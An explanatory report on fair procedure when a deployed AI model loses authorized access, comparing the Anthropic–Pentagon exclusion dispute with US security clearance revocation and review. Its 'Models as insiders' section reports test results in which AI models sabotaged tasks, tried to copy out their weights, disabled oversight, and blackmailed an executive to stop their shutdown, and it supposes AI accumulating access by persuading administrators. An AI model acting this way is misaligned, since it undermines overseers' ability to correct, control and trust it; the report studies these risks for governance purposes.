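# Fair procedure when a deployed AI model loses its authorized access

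## What does it mean for an AI model to lose authorized access?

An AI model has authorized access when a government agency or a company permits it to run in certain systems, reach certain data or perform certain actions. The organization that uses the model is its deployer, and the company that develops or supplies it is its vendor. A deployer might withdraw access because, for example, the model leaked a file, the contract ran out, or the deployer stopped trusting the vendor. Fair procedure concerns who hears about the decision beforehand, who has to prove what, and who can overturn it.

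Much of the relevant law is American and was written for people and ordinary suppliers. One part governs security clearances, the official findings that let a person see classified information. Another governs the exclusion of companies from government contracts. In 2026, the Pentagon applied this second part to AI by excluding Claude, Anthropic's model family. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a district court struck down one version of the exclusion and an appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one.

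### The layers of permission

In government use, a model's authorized access depends on at least four permissions, which different bodies grant and which can lapse separately. Claude's position in 2025, before the dispute, is an example.

The vendor holds the outermost permission. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon agency that vets contractors gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, which let the company support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Losing the clearance would stop Anthropic's classified work, while losing only the contract would end the work under that agreement and still let the company bid for the next one. Losing eligibility for contracts altogether is far worse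 because it shuts out every model the company makes, including models it has not trained yet.

Authorization can also apply to the system that hosts the model. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for "FedRAMP High" and "Impact Level 4 and 5" workloads. FedRAMP is the federal security review for cloud services, and the impact levels are the Pentagon's own scale. These grades are the highest for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Anthropic tells its public-sector customers that both schemes certify cloud services and that a model is a software component running inside a certified service, so it is slightly imprecise to say that Claude itself held these authorizations.

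Even so, the host admits models by name. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) listed two Claude versions, 3.5 Sonnet v1 and 3 Haiku, for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division offers models. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) mentioned later versions only as possible additions. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced other vendors' models in the same way. A model version can therefore be removed from the list while the host keeps its authorization, or the host can lose its authorization and every model on it loses access. The effect depends on whether there are alternatives. Work at FedRAMP High could move to Google's cloud, where Claude is also available at that level. Work with data under US arms-export rules would stop, because that data may go to Claude only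 through Bedrock.

A third permission covers the particular use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, and the Pentagon's tests include prompts based on its intended scenarios. Contract terms can narrow the use further. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Withdrawing approval for one use stops that task, while the same weights keep running elsewhere. Some problems with a particular use can be addressed without withdrawing approval. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran the general commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its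 partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

The innermost layer of access is the credentials held by an agent, a model that acts through software tools. These credentials include its accounts, keys and tool permissions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents which staff build on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, may operate on data at Impact Level 5. Cancelling a credential removes one agent from one database, and an administrator can easily reverse it. It may even be good routine maintenance. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), by a former head of the UK's personnel-security authority and an AI researcher, points out that employees accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to be capable of accumulating access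 too, for instance by persuading a systems manager that a task is impossible without it.

If a model loses an outer permission, such as its vendor's eligibility, the deployed copies keep working until the deployer removes them. According to undisputed evidence in the Claude litigation, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running in a Pentagon system.

### Suspension, revocation, exclusion and non-renewal

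A suspension is a temporary loss of access while somebody establishes the facts. Revocation is the final withdrawal of access that a deployer or regulator had granted. Exclusion bars a vendor or product from a whole class of contracts or systems, whether or not it ever had access to them. Sometimes a deployer lets a contract expire and buys something else.

These may look identical on the day to the people running the affected system. The law treats them differently because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "due process" only when the government deprives a person of life, liberty or property. Companies count as persons for this purpose, as Judge Garcia (2026) confirmed for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. But a company has no general right to the government's next contract, so non-renewal ordinarily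 needs no hearing. The judge in the Claude case, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, accepted that the Pentagon is free to pick its AI vendor and lawfully end its contracts.

Exclusion ordinarily triggers a right to fair procedure. Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, was on a public Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies", and federal law bars listed companies from certain contracts and grants. The listing damaged Hesai's reputation and took away its right to be considered for government work on the same terms as everyone else. Garcia held that this combination entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and answer it before the decision became final. Hesai did not have to name a contract it would otherwise have won.

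Suspension and revocation are harder to classify because their effect depends on the layer at which access is removed. Cancelling an agent's database key probably takes nothing from the vendor that the Constitution protects. Publicly withdrawing a product from every agency on security grounds starts to look like a de facto exclusion of the vendor. When advance warning would defeat the purpose of an action, courts let the government act first and hear objections afterwards, and a short suspension fits that pattern better than a permanent bar does. These constitutional rules bind only governments. A private deployer's duties to its vendor come from their contract and ordinary commercial law.

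### How much procedure is enough

Once the government threatens a protected interest, US courts decide how much procedure it owes by applying the test that Justice Powell (1976) set out for the Supreme Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to tell him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited further evidence. He replied in writing but still lost his benefits. He then sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a full evidentiary hearing before the benefits ended.

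The test weighs three things:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, together with the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and effort that the extra safeguards would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and he could collect back payments if he won later. Powell acknowledged, however, that a recipient whose benefits were wrongly cut off might wait more than a year. The evidence consisted mostly of doctors' reports, which a claimant can answer on paper. The Court contrasted the case with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where it had required a full hearing before the government cut off welfare payments because those recipients could lose their means of living while they waited.

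For an AI vendor, some of the test's factors favor less procedure and others favor more. Evidence about a model usually consists of logs, test results and configuration files, which resemble medical reports more than disputed testimony. This suggests that a written exchange will often be enough. But the vendor's loss is harder to repair than Eldridge's, because no one will later compensate it for contracts that went to a competitor. When the Northern District of California applied the test to Anthropic, it gave heavy weight to the risk of error because the Pentagon's assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could readily have cleared up.

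Notice means telling a person what is proposed and why, in time for them to answer, as the agency did in its letter to Eldridge. The party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if doubt remains. Eldridge had this burden because the statute required him to go on showing that he was disabled. The standard of proof is how probable a fact must be before the decision-maker may act on it. In most civil lawsuits, it is "more likely than not".

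The burden of proof, which is easily confused with the standard of proof, decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose an agent's account copied a restricted file, and the logs make it equally likely that the agent or a person who had borrowed the account did it. Under a "more likely than not" standard, neither explanation is proved. The agent therefore keeps its access if the agency must prove a breach, but loses it if the vendor must prove that the agent is safe.

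The standard of review applies when a court or appeal body examines an earlier decision. A reviewer who considers the matter afresh can substitute a different judgment, while one who asks only whether the decision was arbitrary may have to uphold a decision they disagree with.

### Models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and uncontrolled behavior, argue that security clearances for humans are a relevant precedent for AI models. They start from the US government's definition of insider risk, in which someone has authorized access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that damages national security, so intent is not required. AI models now have authorized access, and in tests they have sabotaged tasks, tried to copy out their own weights and tried to disable oversight. Martin and Mercer reach the same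 conclusion more directly. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, then replace "person" with "entity" so that it can include AI models.

The behavioral evidence comes mainly from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke misbehavior. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, with control of a fictional company's email, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he called off its shutdown. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic tested showed some tendency to blackmail, though a later Claude model did so at a rate near zero. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such results do not show how a model will behave in deployment, but they still call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is reasonable as a claim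 about harm, since a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it. But it does not follow that the same procedure suits both, and the comparison is weak in several respects.

Unlike a cleared officer, who is one person with one record, a model version may be running as many copies in unrelated systems. Every copy shares any defect in the weights, but each copy's behavior also depends on the prompts, tools and data around it. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep editing a system's instructions until its behavior shifts. An incident at one agency might therefore justify withdrawing the model everywhere, or only fixing the setup at that agency, and someone has to find out which. The deployer has an advantage over a clearance investigator here because, as Graves observes, an institution can pause, copy and probe a model in ways that it cannot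 with a human officer.

People can also change while remaining the same person, but a deployed Claude model in a Pentagon system stays fixed until a newly trained model replaces it. Good behavior over time tells us something about the fixed weights, but it cannot show that they have reformed. Strictly speaking, the corrected successor has no record. Whether it inherits its predecessor's permission depends on what that permission covered. Amazon's approvals named specific model versions. Anthropic, however, updates Claude for Government, its own FedRAMP High application, with its latest commercial models, so the product keeps its status while the model inside it changes. Martin and Mercer worry that upgrades may get less scrutiny than first deployments did. Graves would re-vet models periodically, as the clearance system does with people.

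A person who loses a clearance may lose a career, but a model has no livelihood, so the concern that decided *Goldberg* does not apply. This is true whether or not a model has other claims of its own. The vendor has revenue and a reputation to lose, so the evidence may concern the model while the loss falls on the company. This can lead to unfair results in two ways. A vendor may be harmed by a fault that the deployer's prompts introduced, or a deployer may remove a model because it distrusts the vendor. In the Claude litigation, for example, the government conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

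Martin and Mercer list security measures for humans and AI side by side, and most of the entries match. But under sanctions, their example for people is disciplinary measures, and for AI it is decommissioning. Decommissioning is much less selective than acting at the layers above, where a deployer can cancel a key, end one use or replace one version and leave the rest alone.

It is unclear whether any jurisdiction has a dedicated procedure for revoking a model's access. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person" or "personnel" and may not naturally cover AI models. They recommend that the government define which behaviors disqualify a model and set protocols for containment, revocation and formal review. Their findings suggest a gap in US federal insider-risk policy but don't show what the European Union or other jurisdictions provide. US supply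 chain law does give excluded parties a route to court. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that, under a 2018 statute, a party notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. An agency that quietly takes one model version off one task would not obviously trigger that right.

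## How is a person's security clearance revoked and reviewed?

An employee of an American defense contractor who may lose a security clearance gets written reasons, a hearing before a judge and an appeal. The case goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), an office of Pentagon lawyers, some of whom serve as administrative judges. Outside courts rarely review whether those judges decided correctly, so the employee has little protection beyond this internal procedure.

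Four texts supply the rules. Executive Order 10865, *Safeguarding Classified Information Within Industry* (1960), lists what the government must give a contractor's employee before revocation of a clearance becomes final. Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), sets minimum review rights across the executive branch. Department of Defense Directive 5220.6, *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), sets the steps and deadlines for carrying out the 1960 order. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has applied to every executive agency since June 2017, provides the criteria.

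The contractor procedure has changed little since. In 2025 the Pentagon added a review proceeding for federal employees, service members and some contractors with access to specially restricted intelligence. The change did not affect contractors' ordinary Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups* (2025). Cefola still applied Directive 5220.6 in *ISCR Case No. 25-01046* (July 2026).

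### The report and the suspension

Most cases start when somebody reports a problem. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02477*, Ross (2026) decided the case of an engineer who had belonged to a three-person computer security team at an Air Force base. The team had to audit certain systems every day for signs of intrusion. In July 2022 it allegedly switched to weekly audits, and the logs showed long stretches with no audits. A supervisor in another state noticed the problem in November.

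The employer and the Air Force unit investigated. In February 2023 the unit filed a report in the Pentagon's clearance database, accusing the engineer of "willful negligence" and of not understanding his role. The unit also ended his access to the base, and his employer dismissed him a week later. The clearance rules did not govern the loss of base access or the dismissal because neither affected his clearance. The government formally told him why he might lose his clearance more than two years after he lost his job.

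When a report concerns someone who already has a clearance, SEAD 4 directs the official handling it to consider whether the person volunteered the information, answered questions truthfully and has dealt with the problem. The official should also consider an interim suspension. Under the Department of Defense's directive, an assistant secretary may suspend a clearance if there is a "reasonable basis" for concluding that continued access poses an imminent threat and the department's general counsel agrees. The same officials may lift the suspension when new information "conclusively demonstrates" that the threat has gone, which is a much harder standard to meet than the one for imposing it.

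The directive calls for faster proceedings after a suspension but sets no overall time limit. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01271*, decided by Lokey Anderson (2026), the government suspended another engineer's clearance in 2016 after the FBI found Secret emails in his garage. He reapplied in 2019, received formal reasons in 2024 and lost in January 2026, and Lokey Anderson does not explain the gaps.

The procedure can also leave an employee without a ruling. It does not apply when the government withdraws a clearance because the person no longer needs it. If an employer moves someone off classified work, a pending case normally stops, unless a hearing has begun or the judge has ruled. An employee with a suspended clearance can ask in writing for the case to continue. Anyone else may be left with an unresolved accusation and no chance to answer it.

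### The statement of reasons and the answer

If officials cannot find that a clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest", the government sends the employee a statement of reasons. The statement must be as detailed as national security permits, but it need not be as exact as a criminal charge. According to the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 14-05127* (2016), a mismatch between the statement and the evidence matters only if it is large enough to unfairly surprise the employee.

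The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts the background investigations, sent the engineer his statement in May 2025. Its single allegation was that he had failed to conduct the required audits, that an investigation had found willful negligence, and that he had lost access to the base as a result.

An employee has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and a general denial is not enough. An employee who wants a hearing must request it in the answer. If neither the employee nor the government's lawyer requests one, a judge decides from the written record after the employee has seen the government's material and had 30 days to respond. An employee who ignores the statement can lose the clearance without any decision on the merits. The engineer denied the allegation, asked for a hearing and represented himself.

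### The hearing

Ross heard the case over two days in January 2026, after a delay caused partly by a government shutdown that furloughed every DOHA judge for six weeks. The engineer testified and submitted nine exhibits, including the transcript of a call with his supervisor and colleagues that he had recorded with their permission. Ross adjourned the hearing so that the engineer could obtain the transcript.

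After the engineer had presented his evidence, the government's lawyer added a second charge, mishandling protected information, and Ross allowed it over the engineer's objection. Judges may amend the statement of reasons to match the evidence and give either side more time to prepare. The new charge was probably not much of a surprise, since it was based on the same facts as the first, but a late charge can matter because each category of concern has its own list of accepted excuses.

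Employees may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the people who testify against them, with exceptions for secret evidence. A judge may consider a statement from an absent witness if, for example, the head of the agency that supplied it certifies that the witness is a confidential intelligence informant whose exposure would do substantial harm. Judges may also consider classified records that the employee cannot inspect. In both situations, the employee gets as full a summary as security allows, and the judge must take into account that the employee could not challenge the original. The Secretary of Defense or another agency head must then personally review the record before any final decision against the employee.

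Department heads can also bypass the hearing, but only if they personally determine that the normal procedure is incompatible with national security. Nobody can appeal that determination.

DOHA judges work for the same department that brings the case, although the directive requires them to be independent. In February 2026, the *Legal Determination* (2026) by Earl Matthews, general counsel of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), stopped DCSA from running its own hearings for service members and civilian employees, partly because DCSA was also the investigating entity. Executive Order 12968 guarantees an appearance before an authority "other than the investigating entity". Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to honor the right to a lawyer, let people call witnesses and hand over evidence on time. He declared its decisions void and sent the cases to DOHA, including those the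 employee had won. DOHA can rehear those if it finds a reasonable likelihood of harm to national security.

### Who has to prove what

The burdens of proof change during the case. If an employee disputes an allegation, the government must first produce evidence for it. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide by Jones on a recruitment site for cleared workers, quotes a January 2026 decision that puts the required standard at "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance", which is lower than "more likely than not". If logs make it equally likely that an employee or somebody else copied a file, they could still be enough for a finding that the employee did it.

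The government sometimes fails to prove an allegation at this stage. One of its allegations in the garage case was that the man had told a woman on a first date about his clearance and his work. He denied it, and Lokey Anderson found too little evidence to support it.

Once the government has proved a fact, or the employee has admitted it, the employee must explain it or show mitigating circumstances. The Department of Defense's directive also places the "ultimate burden of persuasion" on the employee. Employees may refuse on constitutional grounds to answer questions, but the refusal can itself lead to revocation.

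Any remaining doubt counts against access. The DOHA Appeal Board repeated this rule in *ISCR Case No. 24-01547* when it upheld another judge's decision. A judge may therefore accept that an employee probably poses no danger and still revoke the clearance. Lokey Anderson noted that decisions of this kind can rest on "potential, rather than actual, risk", so no one has to show that a secret leaked.

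The doubt rule applies to the overall judgment about whether the person should have access, after the judge has established what happened and heard the explanation. The judge does not use it to decide which facts are true. The two questions are easy to confuse, especially when the evidence of the incident is weak.

### Mitigation and the whole person

SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence, debt, alcohol and the misuse of information technology. Each explains the concern, then lists facts that may disqualify a person and facts that may reduce the concern. For mishandling protected information, there are four mitigating conditions:

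1. The behavior is unlikely to happen again and no longer casts doubt on the person's reliability, trustworthiness or judgment, because it was long ago, was rare or occurred in unusual circumstances.
2. The person responded well to counseling or further security training and now has a positive attitude toward security duties.
3. Poor training or unclear instructions caused the violations.
4. The violation was accidental, someone reported it promptly, nothing indicates that information was compromised, and it does not suggest a pattern.

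The decision-maker then considers the "whole person", meaning all the reliable information available, good and bad, past and present. Nine factors guide this assessment, including how serious and recent the conduct was, whether the person acted knowingly and voluntarily, their motive and maturity, whether they have changed, and whether someone could pressure them. The factors have no fixed weights, so the decision-maker must use judgment. One serious concern can be enough for revocation even if it never recurred.

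The engineer argued that technical faults had prevented the systems from recording his work, that his informal team leader had approved the weekly schedule, and that his colleagues were responsible for the audits in question. Ross accepted some evidence of technical problems but found that they did not explain months without audits. All three members of the team knew that the audits were supposed to be daily. Ross found it negligent to go along with the change, whether the team did the audits weekly or not at all. The engineer then had the burden of showing mitigation.

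Ross granted him eligibility in June 2026. More than three years had passed, his former supervisor had acknowledged shortcomings in training and oversight, and he now worked more closely with management. Ross also concluded from his testimony that he had "internalized" the problem.

That conclusion depended heavily on Ross's impression of the engineer as a witness. The engineer was still saying that checking his colleagues' work was outside his job. The decision is also inconsistent about how the problem came to light, which it attributes to the supervisor in the findings and to the engineer's request for clarification in the analysis. The inconsistency could matter because SEAD 4 counts it in people's favor when they report problems themselves.

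Although the man with the emails in his garage had seventeen letters of reference, and his violations dated from 2010 and 2011, Lokey Anderson found that no mitigating condition applied. The man had taken the emails home deliberately. In a separate incident, he had found a classified document at home and burned it without telling his security officer because he feared losing his clearance. He also blamed his wife for a series of domestic violence allegations, which counted against him under the guideline on personal conduct. The passage of time helps only if the old behavior no longer casts doubt on the person, and Lokey Anderson thought this behavior still did.

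Under SEAD 4, an agency can continue a person's eligibility with a warning or with conditions such as extra monitoring or restricted access. But if the decision is unfavorable, the employee loses access at every level, so someone who fails to keep a Top Secret clearance does not fall back to Secret.

### Appeal and reapplication

Either side can appeal within 15 days of the judge's decision. The timing of notices favors the government. If the judge rules against an employee, DOHA promptly has the employer informed of the revocation, even though an appeal is still possible. If the judge rules for the employee, DOHA sends its notice only when the decision becomes final.

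The Appeal Board accepts no new evidence. It asks whether the record could reasonably support the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the required procedures, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It defers to the judge on which witnesses to believe. In the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 24-01982*, an employee asked for another chance to keep his job but did not claim that the judge had erred. The board replied that a decision's effect on a career is irrelevant to whether someone is a security risk.

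A proven mistake may not change the outcome of an appeal. In another appeal, the judge had said that an employee owned a California property that actually belonged to his brother. The DOHA Appeal Board agreed that this was an error but still had to decide whether it was harmful.

Appeals can be quick. In the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 25-01118* (2026), a dispute over finances, the statement of reasons came in November 2025, a judge denied the clearance in April, and the Board decided the appeal in June. The engineer's case took more than three years from the Air Force report to the judge's ruling, and most of that time passed before he received his statement of reasons.

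After a final denial or revocation, the employee cannot reapply until one year after the first unfavorable decision. An employer must then sponsor the new application, and the employee must provide evidence that the earlier problems have been corrected or sufficiently mitigated. If DOHA's director decides that the evidence does not justify reconsidering the case, the employee must wait another year.

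Under Department of Defense rules, employees who eventually win can claim lost earnings only if they show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the suspension, denial or revocation was the main cause of their loss and that it resulted from the department's gross negligence rather than an ordinary mistake. A successful claim does not cover lawyers' fees or lost job opportunities.

### What the courts will review

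Much of this procedure for contractors' employees comes from *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an engineer and the general manager of a company that did classified work for the armed forces. The Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, and he lost his job. The boards that reviewed his case relied on statements from informants he never got to question.

Chief Justice Warren held for the Supreme Court that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood without letting them confront the witnesses against them. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution guarantees that right, so President Eisenhower could respond by executive order. Less than eight months later he issued Order 10865, which authorized the clearance program and included a right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for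 secret evidence. The order's protections are fairly detailed, but a later president could narrow them by amending it.

Two years later, in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Court allowed the government to exclude a worker without a hearing. Rachel Brawner was a cook at a privately run cafeteria inside a naval weapons factory. A security officer took away her badge, saying only that she did not meet the security requirements. Justice Stewart, writing for a majority of five, emphasized that the Navy was managing its own installation and that Brawner had lost access to only one workplace. She was free to work elsewhere, and her employer had offered her another job. He added that the government could not exclude someone for openly arbitrary or discriminatory reasons. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that this protection meant little if an official could defeat it by saying "security".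 The engineer who lost access to the Air Force base in 2023 was in a similar position, although the accusation in his file did him more lasting damage.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) largely closed off outside review of the merits. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine repair facility. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to examine the reasons for the denial. By five votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the board had no power to do so. Justice Blackmun's argument has six main premises:

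1. Nobody has a right to a clearance. The government grants one only when this is clearly consistent with national security.
2. The president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution, as part of the role of commander in chief.
3. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure. It may depend on facts that are not misconduct, such as having relatives in a hostile country.
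4. Such predictions require expertise in protecting secrets. An outside body cannot reliably judge whether the agency should have been confident, or how much risk of error is acceptable.
5. The board's ordinary standard of proof would require the agency to justify its decision by a preponderance of the evidence. That conflicts with a rule that resolves doubt against access.
6. Courts traditionally stay out of military and national security decisions unless Congress specifically provides otherwise, and Congress had not done so here.

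The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. Justice White, in dissent, thought the civil service laws also entitled Egan to a review of the reasons for the denial.

The premises about prediction and expertise depend most on the subject being human. People have private loyalties, fears and debts, and an investigator cannot put the same person through a crisis a hundred times. A tester can do something close to this with a fixed model version, and outsiders can repeat the test, which weakens the claim that only the agency can make the judgment. Prediction is still necessary because a model may behave differently with untested prompts or tools, and someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. The conflict over the standard of proof also depends partly on prediction, because the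 doubt rule exists to deal with uncertainty about future conduct.

The other premises would apply to software in much the same way. The president's authority over secrets does not depend on who or what would have access to them. But this argument is weaker when a model handles only unclassified material.

*Egan* remains a serious obstacle for employees. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court relied on *Egan* in April 2026 to reject a man's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination.

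Courts may be more willing to review constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), decided after *Egan*, the CIA had dismissed a covert technician after he disclosed that he was gay. A statute let the agency's director dismiss anyone when he deemed it "necessary or advisable" in the country's interests. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave courts no standard for judging whether a dismissal was justified under the statute. But Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims, so the technician could still argue that the dismissal violated his constitutional rights. The trial judge would have to control the disclosure of evidence to protect the agency's secrets.

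## How consistent are clearance decisions?

Courts rarely review whether a clearance decision was right, so the executive branch largely has to keep its own decisions consistent. Since the early 1990s, auditors have found that it gives people different procedures for the same clearance. It is harder to establish whether people with similar records get similar results. Federal courts also disagree about which complaints they may hear.

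### Different rights for the same clearance

The engineer got a full hearing because he worked for a contractor. Service members and the Pentagon's civilian employees have had a separate track for decades, although a Secret clearance opens the same category of information to all of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Security Clearance Adjudication and Appeal Process* (2003) compared the two tracks. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) found both still operating a decade later. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The main differences at that time were as follows:

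| | Contractors' employees | Service members and civilian employees |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the statement of reasons | 20 days | 30 days |
| Sight of the investigative material | After the first answer | Before the first answer, on request |
| Hearing judge's power | Decides the case | Recommends a result |
| Cross-examination | Yes | No |
| Last reviewer | Three DOHA lawyers, who look for legal error | A three-member board in the person's own service or agency, which reads the whole file and accepts new evidence |
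| Clearance during the case | Normally stays in force | Lost once the adjudicator rejects the person's answer, if not before |

Contractors' employees did better on the points that matter most in a factual dispute, but they had to answer before seeing the investigative material, and their final appeal was narrower.

The split arose partly by chance. William Greene worked for a contractor, so the 1960 order that followed his lawsuit covered only contractors' employees. In 1994 the Pentagon gave Congress two reasons for keeping the tracks separate. It assumed that a contractor's employee who lost a clearance would probably lose the job too, while a civil servant could move to other work. It also thought trial-type hearings for everyone would be too slow and expensive.

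The Inspector General replied that staff cuts during the 1990s had left far fewer jobs to move people into, and recommended a single process. The Pentagon general counsel's office refused, calling the analysis "fundamentally flawed". It objected in particular that the Inspector General had treated the referral of a contractor case to a judge as if it were a formal denial. That objection affects the number of stages counted in each track, but doesn't address the complaint that the government gave its own personnel fewer rights.

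Some appeal boards also had organizational ties to the officials whose decisions they reviewed. At Washington Headquarters Services, which handled several smaller Pentagon agencies, the adjudicators and the board's president belonged to the same directorate. GAO's *Administrative Due Process* had already reported that officials hearing appeals at the Pentagon and the State Department had either taken part in the original decision or sat in the same chain of command.

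People whose cases never reached a decision were worse off. According to GAO's *Security Clearances* (1992), about 11,500 people in the Army, Navy and Air Force, 70 percent of those suspended, had lost access on security grounds without their service's central clearance office hearing the case. Because nobody had formally revoked their clearances, they had no revocation to appeal.

Intelligence agencies follow different procedures. After 2021, ClearanceJobs described the Defense Intelligence Agency as an exception because it followed the Pentagon's fuller procedure while its counterparts offered less. Even the right to appeal a dismissal is in dispute. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided court told the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to allow appeals by officers they had fired over diversity work. The government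 has asked the full court to reconsider.

### An unfinished consolidation

In January 2021 the Pentagon adopted something close to the Inspector General's recommendation. FCW's *DOD moves to centralize security clearance disputes* (2021) quotes an order by Ezra Cohen, then acting undersecretary for intelligence and security, giving DOHA all hearings, appeals and final revocations for contractors, civilians and service members. The Pentagon set a deadline of September 30, 2022.

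It then changed course. In ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA Due Process and Appeals Procedure* (2025), the retired clearance investigator William Henderson traces the change to an unpublished memorandum of April 2023, which he assumes canceled Cohen's order. From December 2024, DCSA, the agency that runs the background investigations, offered its own hearings before making a final decision. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* (2026) describes limited hearings, held by video with no witnesses and no recording. A lawyer could attend but could address the official only briefly at the end. DCSA updated these rules on February 6, 2026, the same day the Pentagon's general counsel ordered it to stop holding the hearings.

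In May a Justice Department opinion extended the ban to intelligence agencies, which may not hold these hearings for any of their own staff they helped investigate, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026). An agency that contributes part of the file counts as an investigator, even when DCSA did most of the work.

These changes have moved hearings to DOHA without giving its judges the final say. In mid-2026, DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program* still described their decisions in military and civilian cases as recommendations. The person's own service or agency makes the final decision through its appeals board. The heads of Pentagon components can still suspend or deny access at any time on national security grounds. Cohen's order preserved that power, and the Department of War preserved it in nearly the same words in 2026.

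### Similar facts, different results

The available revocation counts differ widely between organizations. GAO found that the Pentagon revoked the clearances of 16,146 service members and civilian employees in fiscal years 2009 through 2013. Annual revocations for Army service members rose from 354 to 3,092 between 2009 and 2012, while the Air Force's fell from 315 to 238. At the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service revoked 31 clearances in three years and the Transportation Security Administration revoked 12. The Transportation Security Administration had about three times as many cleared employees, so the Secret Service's rate was roughly eight times as high.

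These differences may not be inconsistencies. The Secret Service could have stricter adjudicators, or it could watch its staff more closely and find more misconduct. The types of cases also differ. In 2013, criminal conduct was among the most common reasons for revoking the clearances of the Pentagon's own personnel, while money problems were the most common reason for contractors' employees. A researcher would have to compare people with similar records to detect inconsistency, and GAO's totals are not broken down that way.

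The totals have gaps. Neither department could tell GAO how many people had received a proposal to revoke, and a Homeland Security lawyer said that many employees resign before the final decision. Coast Guard officials said their 2013 figure included some clearances withdrawn for administrative reasons. The Pentagon's database listed more employees with clearances than total employees in five parts of the department. ClearanceJobs' *Government Fails to Track Security Clearance Revocation* (2014) adds that the Pentagon's records showed a statement of reasons for only about 3,000 of its 16,000 revocations. Blank fields were common in that database, so many of the other revocations may have included a statement that nobody recorded.

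Neither department had evaluated the quality of its process or developed department-wide measures for doing so. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees clearances across the government, had no quality measures either. GAO did report that 24 employees took their cases to Homeland Security's final appeals board in 2013, and one got the clearance back. Such a low success rate could mean that the earlier decisions were sound or that the board rarely questions them.

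Henderson says that people who have a DOHA hearing do "about 33%" better than those who rely on the written record. He gives no sample or source, and it isn't clear whether he means percentage points. Even if the figure is accurate, hearings may not cause the whole difference, because people with a convincing story may be more likely to ask for one.

It is unclear how much individual DOHA judges differ. DOHA publishes its decisions in contractor cases, so outsiders can count how often each judge grants a clearance. But a judge with a low grant rate may have received harder cases. To compare judges usefully, researchers would need to know how DOHA assigns cases and compare decisions that involve the same type of concern. Counts of Appeal Board reversals would also be hard to interpret, because the Board is so deferential that it could uphold both decisions if two judges reached opposite results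 on similar facts.

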